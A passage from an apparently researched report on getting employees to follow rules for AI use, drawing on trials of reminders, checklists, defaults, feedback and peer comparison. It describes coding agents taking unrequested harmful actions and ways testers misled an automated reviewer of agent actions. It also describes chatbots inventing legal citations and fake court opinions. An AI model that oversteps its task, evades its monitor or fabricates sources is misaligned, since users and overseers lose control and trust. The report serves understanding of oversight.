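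The obvious equivalent for AI is to supply an approved chatbot good enough that staff have no reason to use another. This would probably help people who break the rules because they lack a tool, but not everyone. The Dutch firm provided well-supported cloud storage, yet over a quarter of those surveyed used outside cloud services in client projects. The researchers suggest that people may simply have kept using the services they were used to at home.

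In the Melbourne survey, 42% of AI users had tools from their employer and 70% used free public ones, so at least 12% were in both groups. Some of them may have had permission to use the public tools, and we can't tell from these totals whether people with an approved tool break fewer rules. An employer could find out by giving the tool to randomly chosen offices first and using network logs to count how often staff in each office uploaded files to public chatbots.

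## Checklists, reminders and defaults

An employer that supplies an approved AI tool can also build its rules into the tool, so that staff see each rule when it applies. Someone who read in March that a person must check every AI-written letter may well have forgotten by June. The same rule can take several forms, each harder to ignore than the last. The table illustrates them with an invented rule that hospital staff must check an AI-written discharge letter before it goes to the patient.

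| Form | What the user sees | What skipping the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A line beside the "send" button asks whether they have checked the letter | Nothing |
| Checklist | Boxes to tick for name, drugs and doses | Ticking boxes without looking |
| Required justification | A box asking why they haven't checked | Typing a reason |
| Default | The letter stays a draft until they choose to release it | One deliberate choice |
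| Technical block | The software won't send the letter until a second person approves it | Not possible in this software |

Most of the evidence on reminders and checklists comes from medicine. The evidence on AI tools is nearly all from 2026 and mostly concerns software developers.

### Reminders to clinicians

Reminders are meant for people who already know the rule. They act on adherence, the last of Pathman's four steps. Arditi, Rège-Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals*, describe them as prompts to recall familiar information when the clinician can use it. In the 35 studies they reviewed, a computer identified the care a patient was due and printed it, usually for the front of the patient's notes.

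Cochrane's 2009 review, *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health*, covers 28 trials of messages that appeared while a doctor was ordering a drug or a test. The table compares both reviews with the figure for printed materials.

| What clinicians received | Comparisons | Median gain in adherence (points) | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen reminder | 32 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 |
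| Paper reminder, all studies | 40 | 6.8 | 3.8 to 17.5 |
| Paper reminder alone | 27 | 11.0 | 5.4 to 20.0 |
| Paper reminder added to other measures | 13 | 4.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Printed materials, such as guidelines | – | 4 | 1 to 9 |

The median on-screen reminder did no better than the median leaflet, but a quarter of the on-screen comparisons gained more than 18.8 points, while a quarter of the printed materials gained more than 9. On-screen reminders seem to have a better chance of a large effect, though Cochrane's reviewers couldn't find any feature that reliably predicted one. Paper reminders may have added less when combined with other measures because those measures had already changed practice in the easier cases. These figures come from different sets of trials, so small gaps between them mean little.

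Patients gained less than the adherence figures might suggest. In the eight comparisons of on-screen reminders that counted events such as reaching a treatment target, the median improvement was 2.5 percentage points. Systolic blood pressure fell by a median of 1 mmHg. Arditi and colleagues were uncertain whether paper reminders helped patients.

A Danish trial that reminded family doctors to run a simple quality check on the tests they did in their own practices had a much larger effect than most. *The effectiveness of computer reminders for improving quality assessment for point-of-care testing* suggests this was because the task was easier than the prescribing decisions in most other trials, and because electronic reminders of this kind were still new to Danish doctors. The researchers expect the effect to shrink as more reminders compete for doctors' attention.

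Johnson and May think reminders also work socially, because clinicians learn from an on-screen message what people outside their team expect. If so, a reminder could strengthen an injunctive norm as well as help clinicians remember, although their overview didn't test this directly.

### Alert fatigue

A trial normally tests one new reminder. A hospital that acts on 20 successful trials shows its doctors 20 reminders, and the doctors start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in their ordering systems.

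A high override rate doesn't prove clinicians are careless. Suppose a system shows a doctor 100 warnings a day, and two of them matter. Reading each one for ten seconds would take about 17 minutes, and a doctor who dismissed them all would be right 98 times. The two that matter look like the rest, so the doctor would miss them too. None of the studies Arditi and colleagues reviewed reported on harms, so they can't show how much attention each new reminder takes from the others.

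One possible remedy is to make clinicians respond before they can carry on. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* reports that on-screen systems requiring a response were more likely to have a positive effect. But Cochrane's summary of the same trials reports no feature significantly associated with the size of the effect, so the evidence for requiring a response is weak. The evidence for requiring a reason is weaker still. The Dutch firm in the shadow IT survey asked staff for a reason before they installed extra software, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the question deterred anyone.

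### The surgical checklist

A checklist takes more effort to use than a reminder, because somebody has to go through it item by item. The most famous is the World Health Organization (WHO)'s 19-item surgical safety checklist. Haynes and colleagues introduced it in eight hospitals and reported in 2009 that deaths in hospital had almost halved. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist.

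In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before the change with about 106,000 after it, in 101 hospitals.

| | Before checklist | After checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009), deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
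| Eight hospitals (2009), complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario, deaths among inpatients only | 1.71% | 1.58% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario, from 0.71% to 0.65%, was not statistically significant. The odds ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the checklist could have cut the odds of death by as much as a fifth or slightly raised them. If the fall was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth having. But the result rules out anything close to the halving in the eight hospitals. Ontario's low starting rate can't explain the difference, because its inpatients died about as often as patients in the eight hospitals and their death rate hardly changed either.

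One explanation is that surgical teams in Ontario weren't really using the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the first three months of public reporting and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, doubted these figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Hospitals counted their own use, and typically a nurse recorded whether the team had completed the checklist, which doesn't show whether the surgeon stopped to listen.

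Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the checklist may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients whose checklist was complete had much lower odds of dying than patients before the change (odds ratio 0.23), while those whose checklist was partly completed did no better. But teams are probably most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in danger, and Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the gap. The same problem arises when comparing people who finished their phishing lessons with those who didn't.

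Poor use is only a partial explanation, because the eight hospitals didn't follow every item either. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether their gains came from the list or from an accompanying change in culture. If culture was the cause, the list works when it gives a nurse permission to interrupt a surgeon. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies with large effects combined the list with extensive team training or used a much longer list. The Michigan intensive-care project also paired its checklist with work on culture. Ontario didn't require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some educational programme or special effort.

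The 2009 study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff tend to do better for a while when they know researchers are watching. Hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. Urbach and colleagues looked for an effect of enthusiasm, but early adopters did no better than late ones. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Among 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five significant changes, so a few local successes were to be expected.

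Both explanations are probably partly right, and the Ontario data can't separate them because nobody watched the operations. An employer that counts completed AI fairness checklists would have the same problem, since the count would show only that people had filled in the form and would rise fastest if they learned to do it quickly.

### Defaults

A default takes effect when a person does nothing, so it doesn't depend on memory or attention. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, doctors who typed a branded drug's name used to prescribe that brand. The health system then changed its software to prescribe the cheaper generic unless the doctor ticked a box. The generic share of prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4% (Patel et al., *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2016).

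That is a gain of 23 points, more than five times the median for an on-screen reminder. The comparison is only before and after, but it's hard to think of anything else that would have moved the rate so far. The case was also unusually favourable, because a generic has the same active ingredient as the brand and few doctors had a reason to object. Some had probably typed the brand name only because it was easier to remember.

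Defaults have less influence when people care about the choice. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI tools that write software and can edit files and run commands themselves. Only 27% usually kept the tool's preselected AI model, and 73% matched the model to the task's difficulty. Developers notice at once if a model is too slow or too weak, whereas a doctor may never notice which version of a drug the pharmacy dispensed.

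Default safety settings seem to hold only partly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked for approval before every file change and command. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, so they mostly kept the cautious default at first. Experienced users gave it more freedom.

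### Permission prompts in coding agents

A permission prompt combines a reminder with a default. The agent does nothing until the developer approves, but approving takes one key press. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 115 software practitioners said they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 interviewees said the prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

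The companies' own records show higher approval rates than these answers suggest. Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. About half of command-line users had also written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

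As with drug alerts, a 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

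These testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk, and that could have made them careless. The decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was not significant. Code review doesn't make up for hasty approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

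Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions as unreliable or incomplete, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

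Prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A developer asked to approve running a script with an ordinary name can't see from the request what instructions the script contains.

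People do push back when they have something they can assess. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny.

### Rules set in advance

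If people can't keep up with prompts, they might do better to decide once and let the software apply the decision. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on every action themselves, and some left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

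People who set rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action individually and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but because they took time to set up, there was no reliable time saving overall.

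People who had to approve each action in Yan's study stopped roughly 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were bad, so participants had cause to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is much closer to real work.

### What the companies changed

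The makers of both leading coding agents have since stopped relying on the developer to approve every step. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which an automated check examines each action before it runs and blocks unsafe ones. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. In August Anthropic made this the default for individual and small-team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

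In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had missed, so adding a tired human to the check would have caught almost nothing more. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so judging the check also requires knowing how much ordinary work it interrupts. At Gusto, a company that uses the setting, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action.

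Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the sample excludes sessions that weren't flagged.

OpenAI made a similar change to its agent, Codex, in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that frequent approval requests had been making users less safe, because some responded by switching to a mode with no restrictions. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet, and a second AI agent reviews any request to go outside the sandbox.

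In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to do four of those seven and stopped to ask a person about the other three. Under the old arrangement, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720. OpenAI's internal security teams accepted the new arrangement. In tests with invented cases, the reviewing agent refused about 90% of actions in which the agent under review had overstepped its task.

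Most of the protection here comes from the sandbox, which fits the advice in OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*. If routine actions keep reaching the reviewer, the guide recommends first redrawing the sandbox's boundary to include them. A block that stops ordinary work is likely to push people into workarounds, as it did in the shadow security interviews. When Codex's reviewer refuses a request, the agent receives a reason, and more than half the time it then finds an acceptable alternative.

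### Where defaults go wrong

Defaults suit actions that are frequent and easy to specify. Software can prescribe a generic because every branded drug either has an equivalent or doesn't. It has no comparable setting for "consider who might be harmed by this model", and the lift-scheduling software in the sticky story would have passed any check that looked only for dangerous commands. A default could open a model card template to prompt a developer to complete the documentation, but the developer would still have to think through what to write.

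Even a good default is wrong for some cases. A patient who reacts badly to a generic needs the brand, and the doctor has to notice the reaction and tick the box for the brand. The more often a default is right, the less practice people get at spotting exceptions. Anthropic's check missed 116 dangerous commands in the experiment, and a developer who has stopped seeing prompts won't be looking for such commands. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can't catch harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

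Whoever sets the default also chooses whose convenience to favor. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to prefer that setting. Anthropic produced the safety data itself, apart from tests it commissioned from outside firms. The earlier default looked more cautious, but users' habits had removed much of that caution in practice.

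Defaults can also change what people do without changing what they think is right. The Pennsylvania doctors didn't have to be persuaded that generics were as good as brand-name drugs, and the result doesn't show that they were persuaded. A doctor who moves to a hospital with the old software may go back to typing brand names. An employee whose chatbot strips out client names automatically may never learn why the names matter and paste them into the next tool that doesn't remove them.

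## Feedback, comparison with peers and sanctions

Software can hold back a letter until someone releases it, but it can't tell whether that person read it. An employer can find out afterwards by checking a sample of the work and telling people how they did. This is audit and feedback, and it has four steps. A hospital whose doctors use AI to draft discharge letters might go about it like this:

1. Choose an indicator, such as the share of letters that reach patients with a wrong drug or dose.
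2. Measure each person. A pharmacist checks 20 letters from each doctor, picked at random.
3. Show each doctor the result beside a comparator, which could be a target or their colleagues' results.
4. Agree an action. A doctor with many errors might decide to compare every draft with the prescription record before releasing it.

The second step is unreliable with small samples. If every doctor let through errors in 10% of letters, a sample of 20 letters each would show no errors for about one doctor in eight, and errors in four or more letters, at least twice the true rate, for about another one in eight. The hospital would be praising some doctors and correcting others because of chance. With 100 letters each, only about one doctor in 500 would appear to have a rate of 20% or more, but the pharmacist would have five times as much to read.

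### What 292 trials found

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026, covers 292 randomised trials among health professionals. In 81% of them, doctors received the feedback, mostly about prescribing or ordering tests. The reviewers analysed trials published up to June 2020, before chatbots were in common use, so the results apply to AI use only by analogy.

In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback on a yes-or-no measure of practice, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so practice stayed the same or got worse in about a quarter of them. The reviewers also pooled the trials, giving more weight to those with more information, and found a mean gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) and an odds ratio of 1.47. The mean can exceed the median if a minority of trials had very large gains or if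 larger trials tended to have larger gains.

The lower median for feedback, 2.7 percentage points against the 4 that Cochrane's reviewers found for printed materials, doesn't show that printed materials work better. The two figures come from different trials, on different behaviours and with different starting rates, and the same odds ratio means fewer points when most doctors already follow a recommendation. Many doctors in the feedback trials had probably already received the guideline, so feedback had to add to any effect the document had. The way trials are combined matters too, since pooling raised the estimate for feedback, whereas Grudniewicz and colleagues found no effect when they pooled trials of printed materials. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to feedback or printed materials could settle which works better.

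The median effect of feedback has also fallen over time. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* reports a median of 7 points in the 2003 edition of the review, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports 4.3 points in a later edition with 140 trials. Practice may already have been better when the newer trials began, or early researchers may have been more likely to publish good results.

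Cochrane's reviewers looked for features that went with larger gains. Feedback did better when it:

- covered the individual's own work, not the team's
- compared the person with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a local champion whom the person already knew
- used interactive methods and didn't rely on a written report alone
- came with help in using it and a plan of action

Feedback also worked better where practice was poor to begin with. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that had a feature with trials that didn't, and those trials differed in other ways, so the findings are fragile. In the edition with 140 trials, repeated feedback was associated with larger gains, but in the current edition it was associated with smaller gains, which the reviewers hadn't expected. Most trials also combined feedback with something else, usually education, so feedback may not account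 for all of the improvement.

### Comparing people with the average

Comparing people with the average of all their peers had no significant effect in the Cochrane analysis. An experiment on household electricity suggests why. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz and colleagues left notes on the doors of nearly 300 homes in a Californian town, telling each household how much electricity it used and how much its neighbours used on average. Households above the average cut their use by about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it increased theirs by about 0.9.

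The average is a descriptive norm, and it pulls people towards it from both sides. Households that used less than average could take the note as permission to use more. Some of the movement could have been chance, because a household with an unusually low reading one week will tend to have a higher one the next. But Schultz and colleagues added a hand-drawn smiling face to some of the notes for below-average users, which introduced an injunctive norm by signalling approval of low use. Those households did not significantly increase their use, although chance would have affected them as much as the households whose notes had no face.

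Suppose an employer tells each of 100 staff how often they check AI output compared with the average. If the 50 below the average improve by 4 points and the 50 above it slip by 3, the overall gain is only half a point. Headlines about how many employees break AI rules may also make careful employees less careful.

### Doctors and antibiotics

The best-known trial of peer comparison was about antibiotics prescribed for colds and other illnesses they don't help. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, is based on the idea that clinicians already know the guidelines, so more education would have little effect.

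Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran the trial for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. They tested three interventions:

- *Suggested alternatives*: when a clinician ordered an antibiotic, the software listed other treatments.
- *Accountable justification*: the software asked for a written reason, which went into the patient's record for colleagues to see. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review that describes the method, reports that a clinician who left the box empty got the entry "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
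- *Peer comparison*: a monthly email told clinicians whether they were among the tenth who prescribed fewest unnecessary antibiotics. The others read that they were "not a Top Performer".

The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of eight combinations of the three interventions, from none to all three, so every practice contributed to all three comparisons. All the clinicians, including those in the control group, first took a short course on the guidelines.

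| Intervention | Unnecessary prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (not significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 |

The control group improved by 11 points, which is more than any of the interventions added to that improvement. The course may have helped, doctors were prescribing fewer antibiotics generally, and the clinicians knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. A clinic that introduced written justifications without a control group would have credited them with the whole 18-point fall, although 11 points of it would probably have happened anyway.

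In an earlier pilot, reported in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three interventions had a significant effect. The pilot was too small to rule out an effect. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives a confidence interval of 0.42 to 2.29 for the pilot's odds ratio.

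The evidence for asking people to give a reason is therefore stronger than the Dutch firm's pop-up for software installers could provide, at least when colleagues will read the answer. But the effect faded after the prompt was removed. Linder and colleagues (2017) tracked prescribing for a year after the interventions ended. In the justification group, it rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, close to the control group's 11.8%. In the peer comparison group, it rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. Linder and colleagues suggest that the peer comparison emails had made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, while the justification box changed their behavior only while it kept appearing.

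Other programmes have lost some of their effect after they ended. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports a "moderately sustained" reduction after monthly peer feedback stopped. In rural China, a package that included monthly meetings to review prescriptions cut antibiotic prescribing for children's colds from 84% to 37% in six months. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* found that the rate was back above 50% a year after the trial ended.

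### Lawyers and invented citations

The emails in Meeker's trial carried no sanction, and there is less controlled evidence on whether sanctions work. In the Swiss phishing experiment, the email threatening compulsory training reduced repeat failures, but it was also a reminder, so the threat may not have caused the reduction. AI companies can sanction customers by closing their accounts, but the most public sanctions for careless AI use come from courts.

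In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers at first stood by the decisions and produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, records this and similar decisions from around the world. It includes a case if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had invented, and leaves out most cases in which one side merely accused the other of doing so.

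Professional bodies responded with written guidance. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. State bars have repeated the message in plainer terms. Langham's (2026) article on the Maryland State Bar Association's website, *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, tells lawyers to assume that any AI system will invent cases, check every citation and read the cases they cite.

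Langham counts 11 American cases in the database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July. People representing themselves were responsible for about six in ten of the 2025 and 2026 cases, and bar guidance isn't written for them. Lawyers accounted for 208 of the 2025 cases and 256 of the 2026 cases.

Most fines fell well short of the headlines. The commonest range was $1,000 to $5,000, and only six of the 155 fines in those two years exceeded $50,000. A federal judge in Oregon imposed $110,000 in fines and legal fees on two lawyers, but the ABA Journal quotes him calling the case "a notorious outlier". Some judges chose a remedy other than money:

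- In Maine, a judge ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports.
- In Pennsylvania, a judge made one lawyer pay $4,000 and another share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

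Both judges were treating a failure to follow guidance by ordering more of it.

Lawyers can also lose the right to practise. A federal appeals court suspended one for six months in June 2026, and the immigration courts then did the same (Board of Immigration Appeals, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, 2026). On 24 November, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended another indefinitely over four invented cases, though she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

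In Langham's figures, courts imposed fines in 19% of the American cases in 2025 and 9% in 2026, and made referrals for professional discipline in 11% and then 3%. These declines are evidence against her view that judges have run out of patience. However, some penalties for 2026 may have come later, since a judge often identifies the fake citation first and holds a hearing on the penalty afterwards.

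Whether a fine deters depends on the chance of getting caught. If checking a brief takes an hour the lawyer could bill at $300, a $5,000 fine outweighs that hour only when skipping the check carries at least a 6% chance of the fine. Suspension and public embarrassment are much worse than a $5,000 fine, so a smaller chance would be enough for a lawyer who thought about them. But no penalty will persuade a lawyer to check a brief if they trust the chatbot and believe there are no errors to find.

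### What a rising count can show

By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases worldwide, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The total has risen every year, and it's tempting to conclude that neither the guidance nor the fines worked. But the count is the product of four things:

recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those with an invention nobody removed × share of those that a court notices and writes about

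Guidance and sanctions are meant to reduce how often AI-drafted filings contain fakes. American cases rose about 14-fold between 2024 and 2025, but we can't tell from that count alone whether this rate rose or fell. If AI drafting tripled in that time and courts became twice as likely to notice a fake, the rate more than doubled. If AI drafting rose fivefold and courts became three times as likely to notice, the rate fell slightly.

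Evidence about the second factor is improving. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, researchers estimate that the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The estimate depends on careful calibration, because the detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the 2026 complaints depending on its settings. Lawyers are certainly using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

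The fourth factor has probably grown too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Lee had found two or three British cases by February 2025, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) now has 100 entries. He warns that the collection, which includes suspected cases, can't show how often different groups make mistakes.

New cases have been falling this year. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. Part of this fall may be due to delays in recording cases. Charlotin's total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of those, so he seems to have added well over 100 older decisions. He will presumably find more from recent months.

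If the fall is real, it came while AI drafting was still spreading, so the rate of recorded fabrications per AI-drafted filing must have dropped. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. The errors may also have become harder to see. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Quickly checking that a case exists would catch a fake case but not an invented quotation from a real one.

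A fair test of sanctions would need to compare courts that treat the same conduct differently. Since 2023, some American judges have required lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI output, and others haven't. Researchers could compare filings in both groups of courts, before and after each order, by running every citation through an automatic checker instead of relying on judges to report errors.

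### What employers could audit

Citations make a good indicator because anyone can look them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A law firm could audit the citations in its own briefs each month and show every lawyer their result.

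An organization that bases feedback or sanctions on an automated citation checker would first need to know how often the checker is wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a test set for such tools, drawn partly from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written any of them. A tool that flags many citations in those briefs would lead to false accusations against careful lawyers. Checking whether a brief describes a case accurately is harder, because a person or a second AI has to read the case.

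Other parts of AI work also leave records. The indicators below are suggestions, and nobody has tested them in a trial as feedback to AI users. People could also easily improve each number without improving their work.

| Indicator | Where the data comes from | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations per 100 | A checker that compares citations with court records | Cite real cases without reading them |
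| AI-written letters sent without any edit | Software logs | Change a comma |
| Projects with a completed fairness assessment | The forms | Paste in the last project's answers |
| Client files uploaded to public chatbots | Network logs | Use a personal phone |
| Planted errors that the reviewer caught | Mistakes the employer inserts on purpose | Learn what planted errors look like |

The first kind of gaming, intended or not, has already reached the courts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of briefs in which every case exists but no lawyer seems to have engaged with the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a post by Brinsa on his own website, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief were false and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account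 of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 staff.

Penalties make people more likely to game the measure. A doctor who gets a private report on her errors has no reason to hide them, but if the report affects her pay, she has a reason to choose easy cases or argue about what counts as an error. Employers could reduce the temptation by keeping feedback private, changing what they measure from time to time, and saving sanctions for people who hide a mistake after someone has pointed it out. The judge in *Mata* penalized the lawyers largely because they defended the fake cases instead of withdrawing them.

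## Opinion leaders and communities of practice

Audit and feedback tended to work better when it involved a local champion whom people already knew. Trials have also tested the influence of trusted colleagues directly, and the median gain is more than twice that for printed materials. There is far less evidence from controlled studies for the broader idea that people learn how to work from the group around them. Most of that research comes from observing apprentices, repair technicians or doctors at work, and some of the groups were teaching their members bad habits.

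### Trusted colleagues

An opinion leader is a colleague whom peers trust and copy, whatever their formal rank. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals*, updated in 2019, covers 24 randomised trials in which opinion leaders tried to persuade clinicians to follow evidence-based guidelines. The leaders taught colleagues informally, ran small groups or visited colleagues at work. Twenty of the trials took place in North America, and most of the clinicians were physicians.

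In the 18 trials that measured whether clinicians followed the recommended practice, the median gain was 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results fell between 3.5 and 14.6. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderately certain. They couldn't tell whether patients benefited, because only three trials contributed data on patient outcomes. No trial reported costs.

| Comparison | Median gain (points) | Middle half of results |
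|---|---|---|
| Any approach with an opinion leader, against none or one without | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leader alone, against nothing | 9.2 | -0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leader alone, against one other approach | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Opinion leader plus other measures, against the same measures | 7.1 | -1.4 to 19 |
| Opinion leader plus other measures, against nothing | 10.3 | 0.6 to 15.8 |

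The 13.8 figure probably comes from only two results, since it lies halfway between the ends of the range. The 7.1 figure is the most relevant to an employer that already trains its staff and sends them reminders, because it is what an opinion leader added to other measures. But in a quarter of those results, practice got worse by 1.4 points or more. The reviewers suggest that some leaders may have pushed one recommendation at the expense of others, or that the groups may have differed from the start.

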